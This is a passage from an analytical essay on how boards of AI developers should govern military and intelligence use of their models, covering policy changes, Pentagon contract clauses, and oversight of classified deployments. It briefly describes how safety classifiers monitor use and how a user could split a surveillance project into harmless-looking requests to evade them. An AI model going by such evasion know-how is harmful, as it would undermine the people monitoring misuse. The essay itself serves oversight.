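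- Customers could generate military content, such as war games and training materials.
- They could also explore possible future uses in a sandbox, an isolated test environment.

The source explained that models had become more capable and reliable, which made it possible to expand their use safely.

By January 2026, the defense terms described by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had expanded to allow offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In 19 months, Anthropic had gone from letting agencies use Claude to analyze intelligence to letting them use it to gather some as well. It is less clear how much the terms on offensive cyber operations changed, since the company may never have considered an authorized military operation "malicious", but Axios' source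 described this permission as new.

Other restrictions remained at first. The court found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of them in talks with the Pentagon that began in fall 2025, and refused to drop only the last two. In February 2026, Amodei stated that the uses barred by those two restrictions had never been part of the company's contracts with the department (Anthropic, 2026), and the court's finding supports him.

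Some online commentators objected that Anthropic's policy gives foreign intelligence analysis only as an example, so the public cannot tell what else the company has allowed. Law enforcement agencies, however, have felt stifled by the policy's limits on surveillance, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*. The article contrasted these limits with OpenAI's rule against "unauthorized" monitoring, which leaves room for surveillance that the law permits.

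Anthropic's rules for ordinary customers have become more detailed. In August 2025 the company clarified its wording on surveillance and law enforcement without changing what it allowed. The present version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. The 2024 policy banned producing or designing weapons, and the *Usage Policy* now also bans developing software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and putting weapons on drones.

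The clause on government contracts in Anthropic's public policy is identical to the 2024 version, and it does not rule out exceptions for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic's red lines on these two uses have lasted because the company insisted on them in each negotiation. Different management could give them up in a negotiation without changing the public policy.

### Who approved the changes

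None of the four companies has publicly attributed its change to a decision by the board. Hassabis and Manyika explained Google's revision, a spokesperson explained OpenAI's, and Clegg announced Meta's. Anthropic's policy refers to "Anthropic's judgment" but does not specify who makes that judgment. The district court's account of the talks with the Pentagon describes Amodei negotiating the terms and mentions no board vote.

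This does not establish that the directors were left out. Companies rarely publish board minutes, and some of the people closest to these decisions were directors. Amodei sits on Anthropic's board, Pichai sits on Alphabet's, and Zuckerberg chairs Meta's. Still, a board acts only by voting at a meeting or giving written consent, so a chief executive who is also a director cannot act for the whole board merely by knowing about a change.

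In January 2024, OpenAI's board consisted of three people who had taken charge after Altman's dismissal and return, and Altman had not yet rejoined it. The public record does not indicate whether they approved the deletion, heard about it afterward, or learned of it from The Intercept. Knowing which of these happened would help show how much control the board had over military work.

### Should directors vote on such changes?

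Delaware law does not require a board to vote on a usage policy. Directors may let executives write and revise company rules, and they have good reasons to. Most revisions have nothing to do with defense. ConductAtlas has recorded five versions of Anthropic's policy, and the latest covers subjects ranging from investment advice to fake product reviews. Deciding whether a model is reliable enough for a new use also takes technical knowledge that many directors lack. A board that had to approve every edit would either slow the company down or start approving whatever management proposed.

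The argument for a board vote is strongest when a company treats its limits as part of its identity. Anthropic argued that giving up its essential restrictions "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". If that is true, executives should not be able to give them up alone, particularly at a public benefit corporation. The executives who negotiate with the Pentagon are also under pressure to close the deal. On a classified network, the developer cannot see how the customer uses its model, so choosing the permitted uses may be the last decision the board can really influence.

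Anthropic's history is another reason for a board to vote on the original limit. An executive could defend each step from analyzing intelligence to offensive cyber operations as a modest extension of the one before. Directors who saw only the latest request might approve it without noticing how far the company had moved. If they had voted on the original limit, they could at least compare the request with it.

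On balance, boards should decide which kinds of military and intelligence use the company allows, and leave individual applications to management. Anthropic made a similar distinction in its dispute with the Pentagon, when it said its two red lines concerned "high-level usage areas" and not operational decisions. Directors can judge whether the company should support offensive cyber operations at all, but they should not choose the targets, and they do not need to review each prompt an agency wants to run.

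### A workable rule

A board could adopt the following division by resolution:

| Change | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting or narrowing a ban on weapons, surveillance or military use | Board vote | OpenAI in 2024, Google in 2025 |
| Exempting a group of customers from a ban | Board vote | Meta in 2024 |
| Allowing a new kind of use under an existing exception | Board vote | Anthropic's permission for offensive cyber operations |
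| Giving another agency an exception that the board has already approved | A named officer, with notice to the board within ten days | A second agency using Claude to analyze foreign intelligence |
| Tightening a rule, or clarifying it without changing what customers may do | Management, with a regular report to the board | Anthropic's August 2025 clarification |

A change's category should depend on its effect, whatever management calls it. The test is whether the new terms allow any customer to do something the old terms prohibited. OpenAI's rewrite would have needed a vote under this test, even though the company described it as a matter of clarity. If a company's lawyers disagree about whether a change meets the test, it should go to the board.

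Directors should see the old and new wording side by side. Google's blog post and Clegg's announcement both left out the prohibition at issue, and a board given only a similar summary could have approved the change without knowing what it was giving up.

The effect of a permission can also change when it applies to a more capable model. Anthropic's original exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, but in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter Level 3 safeguards. Extending an exception to a model in a higher risk category should require a new vote, while a routine update within the same category should require only notice.

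One named officer outside the sales team, such as the general counsel or the head of safeguards, should have the power to grant exceptions within the categories the board has approved. The officer should record the customer, the permitted use, the model, the legal authority the customer relies on, and why they think the safeguards are adequate. Each exception should expire after a year unless the officer renews it. Any director who receives notice of an exception should be able to ask for a board vote on it. No officer, including the chief executive, should be able to waive a red line.

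Some requests need a decision before the next board meeting. Within weeks of the October 7 attack, Microsoft had to decide on Israel's requests for help in finding hostages, and a military customer may want an answer in hours. The board could authorize a committee of two or three directors to approve an urgent new use for up to 30 days, after which the permission would lapse unless the full board confirmed it. The committee should not be able to suspend red lines, because they are the limits a customer is most likely to challenge by claiming an emergency.

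The rule has to cover contracts as well as the published policy. A company that signs an "all lawful uses" clause gives up all its own limits for that customer, even if its public policy stays the same. The same board vote should therefore apply to any contract, amendment or side letter that overrides the policy, including one that a platform partner negotiates on the company's behalf.

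## What the defense contracts say about permitted use

A usage policy limits the Pentagon only if the Pentagon agrees to it in a contract. Commercial customers usually accept the policy when they open an account, but a Pentagon analyst who clicks "accept" has no authority to commit the department. The company has to attach the policy to the agreement or write its limits into the text, and an official with contracting authority has to sign. If the company later tightens the policy, the department can answer that it agreed to the older version.

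### How the limits reach the customer

The type of agreement determines which rights the company has by default. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook with standard clauses and a process for disputes. The Pentagon can also sign an "other transaction", an agreement that it often uses for prototypes and that falls outside most of the rulebook. Under such an agreement, the two sides have only the rights they negotiate.

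*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes Anthropic's July 2025 agreement as an other transaction. OpenAI announced its classified deal in February 2026 without identifying the type of agreement. Contract papers that Biddle obtained suggest that the deal amended OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement, so it is probably an other transaction too.

A sale through a platform partner involves two contracts. The developer licenses its model to the partner, and the partner sells a product to the Pentagon. The developer's limits bind the military only if the partner's contract with the Pentagon includes them. Suppose the developer's license forbids mass surveillance of Americans, but the partner has promised the Army a product for any lawful use. If the Army conducts mass surveillance that the law allows, it has broken no promise. The developer can complain only to the partner, which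 may be one of its largest customers.

A developer can supply the military both directly and through another contractor. Anthropic had a direct agreement with the Pentagon, while Claude reached classified networks separately through Palantir's Maven. Directors who read only the direct agreement would have missed the terms that governed much of Claude's use.

### What the company can do about a breach

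The usual remedies for a breached software license, cutting off the customer or asking a court to stop the misuse, work poorly against the Pentagon. Tillipman explains that under an ordinary procurement contract, a company in a dispute must usually keep performing and seek relief later, usually in the form of money. The statute behind that process does not cover "other transaction agreements", so a company that signs one has only the dispute procedure it negotiated, if any. Courts generally will not order the government to perform a contract, and even a copyright claim against the government can produce only damages.

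Damages do little to enforce a red line. If an agency promises not to use a model to monitor Americans and then breaks that promise, the company may have no measurable loss, because the agency has paid for the service. The people under surveillance are not parties to the contract and usually could not sue under it.

The remaining remedy is termination, which OpenAI named when it published parts of its agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Termination stops future misuse, but it also takes the model away from everyone who was using it properly. It may also be unavailable in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it. On a classified network, the company may never learn of a breach.

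In June 2026, President Trump made these remedies harder to obtain. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires defense and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system their personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including contracts on which those companies are subcontractors. Waivers can last no more than a year.

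The memorandum binds agencies, not companies. But the president has told agencies to prevent companies from having the right to suspend service, so a board that wants that right now has to find an official willing to grant it despite the instruction.

### The January 2026 instruction

Defense Secretary Hegseth had already told the Pentagon to stop accepting suppliers' limits on use. In an AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, he gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The memo also required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

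Tillipman reads the requirement about models as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. This is reasonable, since a model trained to refuse a lawful request enforces the company's policy even if the policy isn't in the contract. Defense One (2026) took the instruction to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a similar clause that would stop AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's discretionary policies.

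Two sensible arguments support the phrase. A commander cannot pause an operation to ask a company whether its policy permits the next step, and Congress and the courts have more right than a software company to decide what the military may do.

The difficulty is that the Pentagon's own lawyers decide first what is lawful, and in classified work their opinion may stay secret. A court may never review it, because people under secret surveillance often cannot prove that anyone watched them. "Lawful" also does not clearly require compliance with the Pentagon's internal policies, which the department can change without Congress. Hegseth's memo created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements.

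### OpenAI's clauses, one by one

OpenAI signed its classified agreement on February 27, 2026, and published extracts the next day. It announced three red lines: no use for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The extracts are more qualified, allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then listing the restrictions below.

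| Subject | Does the published wording add a limit? | If law or policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Private information in intelligence work | No, it mostly restates existing law | Unclear, because the wording sets no cutoff date |
| Domestic surveillance (added in March) | Yes, it reaches data that agencies may legally buy | The limit should survive, though its opening words invite argument |
| Autonomous weapons | No, it applies only where existing rules require human control | The limit probably moves with the rules |
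| High-stakes decisions | No, it applies only where existing rules require human approval | The limit probably moves with the rules |
| Testing of autonomous systems | No, it restates a Pentagon directive | The clause cites the January 2023 version, which may fix the standard |

The February wording on private information requires compliance with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with surveillance laws that already bind the Pentagon. It also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which leaves room for constrained monitoring. It limits domestic law enforcement use to what the Posse Comitatus Act, the main statute on military involvement in policing, and other laws permit. Restating the law has some value because an illegal use would also breach the contract and give OpenAI grounds to terminate it. But the wording would not prevent any legal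 use.

The surveillance clause became stronger after public criticism. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. On March 2, OpenAI announced new wording under which the Pentagon may not intentionally use the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Another sentence explains that this ban includes deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The two sides had not formally signed the wording when Axios reported on it the next day. In September, an OpenAI spokesperson told Biddle that the signed agreement reflected all three red lines.

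The amendment begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman reads as leaving the Pentagon to interpret the limit. The sentence about bought data is a good reason to read it differently. Agencies can generally buy such data legally, so that sentence would have almost no effect if the ban covered only illegal surveillance, and courts try to avoid interpretations that make contract terms pointless. Her concern about the word "intentionally" is harder to answer, because an agency can say that it collected information about Americans only while doing something else.

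OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This commitment would limit which parts of the Pentagon could use the service, but it is not in the amendment's published wording and might not cover the intelligence staffs inside ordinary military commands.

The weapons clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". OpenAI's public red line has no such condition. The gap matters because the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a looser standard than human control. If no other rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause may not restrict the system from directing it. OpenAI relies on other protections to close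 the gap, chiefly its safety stack and supplying the model only through the cloud.

The clause on high-stakes decisions works the same way. It covers decisions that need a person's approval under existing rules. If no rule requires a person to approve the choice of which contractors to investigate, for example, the clause does not require it either.

### What happens if the rules change

OpenAI says its contract locks in surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that later changes cannot loosen the limits. The published clauses only partly support this. They give a full date for Directive 3000.09, but only in the sentence about testing. The surveillance statutes have the year Congress passed them in their names, and lawyers keep using those names after Congress amends the laws, so the years don't establish which version applies. The weapons clause refers to "Department policy"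 without a date.

The unpublished part of the contract may contain a sentence that fixes all these rules in place. In March, The Intercept (2026) described what OpenAI had released as "only snippets". OpenAI's directors should ask to see the exact wording, because the company's public assurance depends on it.

Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, a deadline that NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put at early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. If the new version required less human involvement, a contract tied to current policy would allow more than it did in February.

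The law could also become stricter. A Senate panel approved rules on military AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If Congress enacted such rules, they would narrow every "any lawful use" clause, even if no company renegotiated its contract.

### Hard case: bought data about Americans

Data brokers sell location records, browsing histories and other information that phones and apps collect. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past phone-location records from a carrier, but it did not address buying similar records from a broker. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that agencies may lawfully buy such data. He added that using AI to analyze huge amounts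 of it could amount to mass surveillance, which current law does not prohibit.

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of location records covering ten million Americans. It asks a model to identify everyone who has visited any of 20 foreign consulates, find their homes and list the people they meet. Analysts could once do this for only a few suspects, but a model makes it practical for thousands.

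Under a plain "any lawful use" clause, the company would have no contractual grounds to object if the office's lawyers approved the project. OpenAI's February wording would probably have allowed it too, if the office had a foreign intelligence purpose and followed its own rules on handling the data. The March amendment should prohibit it, because the office would be deliberately tracking Americans with purchased personal data.

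The answer would be much less certain if the office instead asked the model to trace one foreign intelligence officer's phone. The results might still include hundreds of Americans who had been nearby, but the office could argue that it was not intentionally monitoring any of them. Neither side could be sure who was right unless the contract defined surveillance or set rules for handling such results.

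In July 2026 OpenAI published principles for national security work and applied them to its existing Pentagon agreement, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The principles are broader than the amendment in some respects, since they cover everyone within a government's jurisdiction, not only US persons. But they define mass surveillance as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring, so an office with written approval and some internal rules could argue that its project was not mass surveillance. The principles are also company policy, which OpenAI can revise and the Pentagon did not necessarily agree to follow.

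### Hard case: choosing targets

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision. The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. The deputy secretary can waive either review for urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense.

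Suppose an officer asks a model to read intercepted messages and drone reports and rank 60 buildings as possible targets. The officer approves 40 of them in an hour, or one every 90 seconds, and sends the list to aircrews. The aircraft strike only targets that a person has selected, so they are not autonomous weapons under the directive. The model is not part of a weapon, but its ranking may have influenced who died more than anyone except the officer did.

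An "any lawful use" clause probably permits this use, provided the strikes comply with the law of war. That law requires commanders to take feasible steps to verify that a target is military, but sets no minimum time for doing so. The directive is not much more precise. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition, and that in 2016 US diplomats described the vagueness as deliberate. The article adds that it is unclear how the directive applies to AI that plans operations or proposes courses of action to commanders.

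Newspapers have reported a case close to this example. According to Tillipman, the Washington Post found that Claude was generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign through Maven. A board that had secured a ban on autonomous weapons would therefore have been wrong to assume its model had no part in targeting.

OpenAI argues that its model cannot power fully autonomous weapons because that would require running it on the weapon itself, and its contract allows only cloud use. This restriction is useful, particularly for a drone that must operate without a data link, but it does not stop a model in a data center from choosing the targets that someone loads into the drone before launch.

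OpenAI's July principles address targeting more directly. OpenAI does not rule it out, but promises "heightened scrutiny" of systems that automate substantial parts of targeting. Under the principles, people need not approve every action if they make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the time limit and other constraints. A drone swarm hunting tanks within those limits could satisfy the principles and still be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. OpenAI considers the principles consistent with its February restrictions, but a director could fairly ask whether that swarm would cross the company's red line.

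### What The Intercept's documents add

Most of the public evidence beyond OpenAI's own extracts comes from The Intercept's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Biddle reports that the lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. They cover the agreements that the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, and later amendments. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million.

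The papers describe a much closer relationship than a software sale. All four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of coming models and join simulated exercises. In return, they could receive briefings on military operations and threats. OpenAI's February 27 amendment also provides for its engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world.

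Having company engineers work beside the users could help a board, since the engineers may notice a problem that no report would mention. It also increases the company's legal exposure, because its staff are closer to taking part in whatever the customer does. Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, sees a conflict of interest in letting companies forecast the risks of their own products.

One disputed document, an updated contract labeled P00003, required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models for national security uses with "minimal refusal rates". A separate page showed that OpenAI and the government had both signed off on a version of P00003 on February 6. When Biddle asked whether the document was final, a Justice Department lawyer confirmed that it was. Hours later, after Biddle contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told him to disregard the confirmation.

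OpenAI responded that the document was an earlier draft. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the company had rejected the wording, that the department had agreed to remove it, and that the signed contract did not include it. The Pentagon also denied that the phrase appeared in any active contract with OpenAI. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was labeled a draft. The February 27 version has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

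The documents are strong evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, but weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to supply one. Two parties with access to the contract deny that it contains the phrase "minimal refusal rates", though both have reasons to want the controversy to end. Even without that phrase, the contract could require OpenAI to reduce refusals, so directors should ask what the clause now requires and how often the military version refuses compared with the commercial one.

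The February 27 amendment also contains a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section. The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, so the absence does not show that they accepted less oversight.

### What Google, SpaceX and others accepted

Much less is known about the other suppliers' terms. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms it had received, but no published contract shows whether any of them got or wanted the same restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's May 2026 announcement about classified networks named seven companies. The Pentagon later added Oracle.

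Claw Times, a news aggregator, cites the Guardian as reporting that all seven companies accepted "any lawful use". That would match Hegseth's instruction, but the contracts could still include other limits, since OpenAI's combines similar wording with its surveillance clause. Hashim (2026), in *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears*, reports that some of the contracts require human oversight of autonomous missions. Outsiders cannot tell whether such a requirement goes beyond Directive 3000.09 without seeing the contract text.

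There is even less evidence about SpaceX, which supplies xAI's models. In March, Sam Altman told OpenAI employees that he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". This was a rival's prediction, made two months before the May announcement. But it illustrates the pressure on a board that insists on limits, because the Pentagon can turn to a supplier with fewer.

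The same words can also commit different suppliers to different things. A chipmaker such as NVIDIA has little control over individual uses anyway. If a cloud company such as Amazon promises the Pentagon any lawful use of everything on its platform, it may be promising uses that a developer's license forbids. Amazon was still negotiating its agreement late on the night before the announcement, according to The Next Web. Directors at a cloud company should check that a deal made that quickly does not conflict with developers' licenses.

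### Questions to ask before approving a contract

Directors should first read the complete signed agreement, including every amendment and any contract with a platform partner. If security rules prevent some directors from reading it, a cleared director or lawyer should read it for the board. Directors can then ask management the following questions and request the clause that supports each answer.

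- Who can check how the customer uses the model? OpenAI's July principles mention audit logs and misuse classifiers as possible safeguards, but a possible safeguard gives the company no right to anything. The contract should specify who keeps the logs, how long they keep them, and who may inspect them. If company staff cannot see the logs, a government inspector general could review them and confirm whether the customer has stayed within the agreed uses.
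- Must the customer tell the company before it uses the model for something new? Moving from summarizing reports to proposing targets should require written notice, even if both uses are lawful. So should a new legal interpretation that widens what the customer may do, or a waiver of Directive 3000.09.
- Can the company suspend one use without ending the whole contract? OpenAI's principles contemplate narrowing or suspending a partnership, but its published clauses contain no such right. Since the June memorandum, agencies are unlikely to let a supplier switch off a system by itself. A more realistic clause would require the customer to pause a disputed use within a fixed time, with an exception for operations already under way, while a named senior official reviews it.
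- Do the same limits bind every subcontractor and platform partner? The partner should have to put them in its own government contract, pass on any report of misuse, and get the developer's consent before changing them. The board should also know whether a dispute over one contract could cost the company its work as a subcontractor on others.
- Who controls updates? Hegseth's memo set a goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test a military version. The company needs the right to hold back a model that has failed its own safety tests. It also needs to know whether it can update a classifier without permission, because the government could treat a new block on harmful requests as a modification that requires its approval.

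## Overseeing classified deployments the board cannot fully inspect

A contractual right to inspect logs helps directors only if someone can read the logs and tell the board what they show. The company may have no access to logs on a classified system, and an employee with access may commit a crime by describing them to a director who lacks a clearance. A board therefore has to find out what its company can see before deciding what to ask for.

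### What Anthropic and OpenAI can see

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no direct view of the Pentagon's use of its models and could not read its own monitor's risk scores. Anthropic's directors therefore could not have learned from the monitor whether it was rating prompts as dangerous. The government had first argued that Anthropic kept a back door into its deployed models, but it backed away from that claim in court.

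OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, as the company describes it, should let it see much more of how its model is used. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that it supplies the model only through the cloud and keeps full discretion over its safety stack, including running and updating classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for prohibited uses. It also wrote that engineers with security clearances help the government use the system and that cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says these arrangements let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its red lines.

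The evidence for the two arrangements differs in quality. A court examined Anthropic's arrangement, while OpenAI published its own description of its arrangement the day after signing the deal. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", but he was a rival who had just lost the same customer, so his opinion is also weak evidence.

If OpenAI's design works as described, a classifier could flag a request to find the home addresses of American protesters, and a cleared researcher could read the surrounding requests and judge whether the user had broken the agreement. Other breaches would be harder to spot. A request for the ten addresses where a phone was most often located is routine if the phone belongs to a foreign spy and a possible breach if it belongs to an American, and the request may not show whose phone it is. An analyst could also split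 a surveillance project into hundreds of requests that each look harmless. Once an answer leaves the cloud, OpenAI has no obvious way to see what an officer does with it.

Even a good alert may not reach the directors. A report that describes a classified prompt is probably classified too, so only the cleared researchers may see the information. OpenAI's account describes what its staff will do but does not mention a report to the board.

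### Which directors need a clearance

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the company must need access to classified information to meet a legitimate government requirement.

Three officials must hold personal clearances at the same level as the company's clearance. The senior management official, usually the chief executive or president, is accountable for the classified work. The facility security officer supervises the protection of secrets. A third official runs the program for detecting insider threats, such as an employee who might leak information. One person can hold more than one of these posts.

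The company must also list everyone else with the authority to influence its management or its classified work, which normally includes the directors. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.7 Procedures*, the government can either require each of these people to have a clearance or let the company formally exclude them from classified information.

In practice the chair of the board needs a clearance and most other directors do not. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5220.32 Volume 1* (2018), a manual for the officials who process clearances, requires one for the chair and for any director who could rotate into the chair under the company's bylaws. If a company has no chair, a majority of its directors need clearances, according to a small-business briefing from DCSA (2024), the Pentagon agency that handles facility clearances. Only US citizens are eligible for clearances.

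To exclude the others, the board passes a resolution and sends the government a copy. In the standard wording, the board affirms that the excluded director does not need classified information and will not have it, and that the director's position would not enable them to "adversely affect the organization's policies or practices" in performing classified contracts.

That last statement is awkward for an AI company because its excluded directors may vote on red lines, contract renewals and demands that a customer stop a particular use, all of which could affect classified work. The sensible reading is that these directors may set general policy but not interfere with how the company carries out a classified task. However, an agency that disliked a vote could read the wording more strictly. The company should get DCSA's view in writing before it adopts the resolutions, because it will be in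 a weaker position once a dispute has begun.

The rule may also apply to people outside the board. Anthropic's trustees elect most of its directors, which seems to give them indirect authority over management. The manual requires a corporation to exclude its parent organization unless the parent has its own need for access, and the government might treat the OpenAI Foundation as a parent because it appoints every OpenAI director. The foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release, so if the foundation were excluded, the committee could have that power without access to the results of classified tests of the model.

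Changes in personnel create another gap in oversight. A new chair may serve under a temporary exclusion while the government investigates them for a clearance, as long as a cleared employee can perform the chair's security duties. During that period, the chief executive could be the only director with access to classified information.

### Why a clearance is not enough

A clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information but does not entitle them to see any particular piece of it. Whoever holds the information must also decide that the person needs it to perform the classified contract or program, a requirement known as need-to-know. The most sensitive programs also have their own lists of approved people. A former NSA director on a company's board could not automatically read about an operation that began after he left the agency.

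Need-to-know depends on what the government's work requires, but directors want the information to supervise their company. An official could reasonably conclude that an engineer needs mission details to keep the model running and that the board chair does not. Under Delaware law, a director can normally see almost any company record relevant to the job, but that right does not override federal secrecy law. The best time for a company to settle the question is before it signs, by having the contract specify which directors the customer will brief and on what subjects.

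### The security committees of foreign-influenced companies

Some contractors with foreign owners already have cleared board committees. When a foreign owner could influence a company that holds US secrets, the government may require an agreement that limits the owner's role. Every such agreement requires a permanent government security committee of the board, according to *How FOCI Boards Work*, a guide from ISI Defense, which sells services to contractors. The facility security officer advises the committee, and the committee's chair must agree to the officer's appointment.

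Older guidance from the Defense Security Service (now DCSA) requires the outside directors at these companies to be US citizens who live in the country, have no previous involvement with the company or its foreign owner, and hold clearances at the company's level. A frontier developer could voluntarily adopt these strict independence standards for some of its own cleared directors.

The committees' job, however, is to guard against foreign influence. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5220.32, Volume 2* (2014) lists the aims of the foreign-influence rules, which include keeping foreign interests from obtaining secrets or harming classified contracts. A committee could fully meet those aims while an agency used the company's model to monitor Americans. An AI company that copies the arrangement has to add the customer's use of the model to the committee's duties, and the government has no obligation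 to help with that.

### A nine-member board with two cleared directors

A hypothetical developer has nine directors. The chief executive and the independent chair hold Top Secret clearances. The board has formally excluded the other seven from access to classified information, and two of them could not hold clearances anyway because they are not US citizens. One of the company's cleared engineers works beside an intelligence unit and sees the unit using the model to track Americans, which the contract prohibits.

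The engineer tells the facility security officer what they saw, in a room approved for classified conversations. As the senior management official, the chief executive must "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations" and so has the strongest claim to hear the details. But the unit is using the model on a government network, and the agency could argue that this is its own operation, not the company's. The chair has no similar rule to cite and depends on the agency accepting that she needs to know. Suppose the agency lets both of them hear what the engineer saw but refuses to show them its legal opinion.

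The two directors cannot pass classified facts to the other seven, even in confidence or in different words. A director who did so could face prosecution, and the government can revoke a company's clearance if the company cannot or will not protect secrets. The two can share only what the agency has confirmed is unclassified, so the company should agree on standard wording with its customers in advance. The chair might then be able to tell the board that the committee has reviewed a possible breach of a red line by one customer, considers the evidence strong, and recommends demanding that the customer pause the use. She would leave out the unit, the type of data and the number of people affected.

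The seven can still test that recommendation without hearing any secrets. They can ask whether the chair saw the evidence herself or relied on the chief executive's summary, whether she got advice from a cleared lawyer who did not negotiate the contract, and whether anyone on the committee or in management disagreed. They can also ask what the agency refused to show her. She may need the agency's approval to answer that, but her answer would help the directors judge how much confidence to place in the rest.

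The full board votes on a resolution that contains no classified information. It instructs management to give notice of a suspected breach, ask for a pause within ten days, and decline to renew the contract unless a named senior official confirms in writing that the use has ended. If all nine directors attend, the resolution needs five votes, so the two cleared directors must persuade at least three others. The seven directors without clearance would have a good claim to legal protection, since Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on a committee or an officer, but the claim would be weaker if they had asked no questions.

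Ordinary minutes record the vote and the questions. Any classified notes belong in an approved storage facility. The government approves storage separately from the clearance, so the company may not have such a facility. If it doesn't, the agency would have to keep the notes.

The two cleared directors may disagree. The chief executive signed the contract and may not want to lose it, so he should brief the committee but not be able to block its report. The board could let the chair call a full vote on her own. Adding a third cleared director who is independent of management would be better still, although the company would have to persuade the government that this person needs access.

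In the hardest case, the agency decides that even the existence of a problem is classified. The chair then cannot tell the seven uncleared directors anything, and even a prearranged signal, such as leaving a routine sentence out of her report, could reveal a secret. The board can prepare by delegating some powers to the committee. Delaware law allows a committee to exercise most of the board's authority, so the cleared directors could withdraw the company's engineers or refuse a renewal without explanation. The other seven would have to accept that they might never learn the reason.

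### A reporting system that respects secrecy

Directors' duty of oversight requires a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system. Classified work makes that harder but does not remove the duty. A workable system for a frontier developer would have five parts.

**Unclassified counts.** Every quarter the whole board should receive numbers that reveal no missions. An invented report for a company with five classified deployments might look like this:

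| | Two deployments with company-run safeguards | Three deployments the company cannot see into |
|---|---|---|
| Requests flagged by classifiers | 140 | Unknown |
| Flags reviewed by cleared staff | 126 | None |
| Suspected breaches reported | 4 | 0 |
| Exceptions to the usage policy in force | 1 | 2 |
| Decisions changed after someone objected | 1 | 0 |

The zero for suspected breaches in the last column is nearly worthless, because nobody at the company could have noticed one. Directors would miss this if a report gave only the total of four, so they should always see how many deployments the numbers cover. They should also ask about the 14 flags that nobody reviewed. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, since a count of stops alone can mislead.

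Counts are less reliable because the people who supply them decide what to count. Management can make a bad quarter look better by labeling incidents as minor. The customer can also refuse to release a number, sometimes with good reason, since a sudden rise in requests could reveal that an operation had begun. Combining several customers' figures and delaying them by a quarter would reduce that risk. The Pentagon planned in March 2026 to convene a working group of AI developers, cloud companies and its own officials, and that group could agree on which figures are safe to release.

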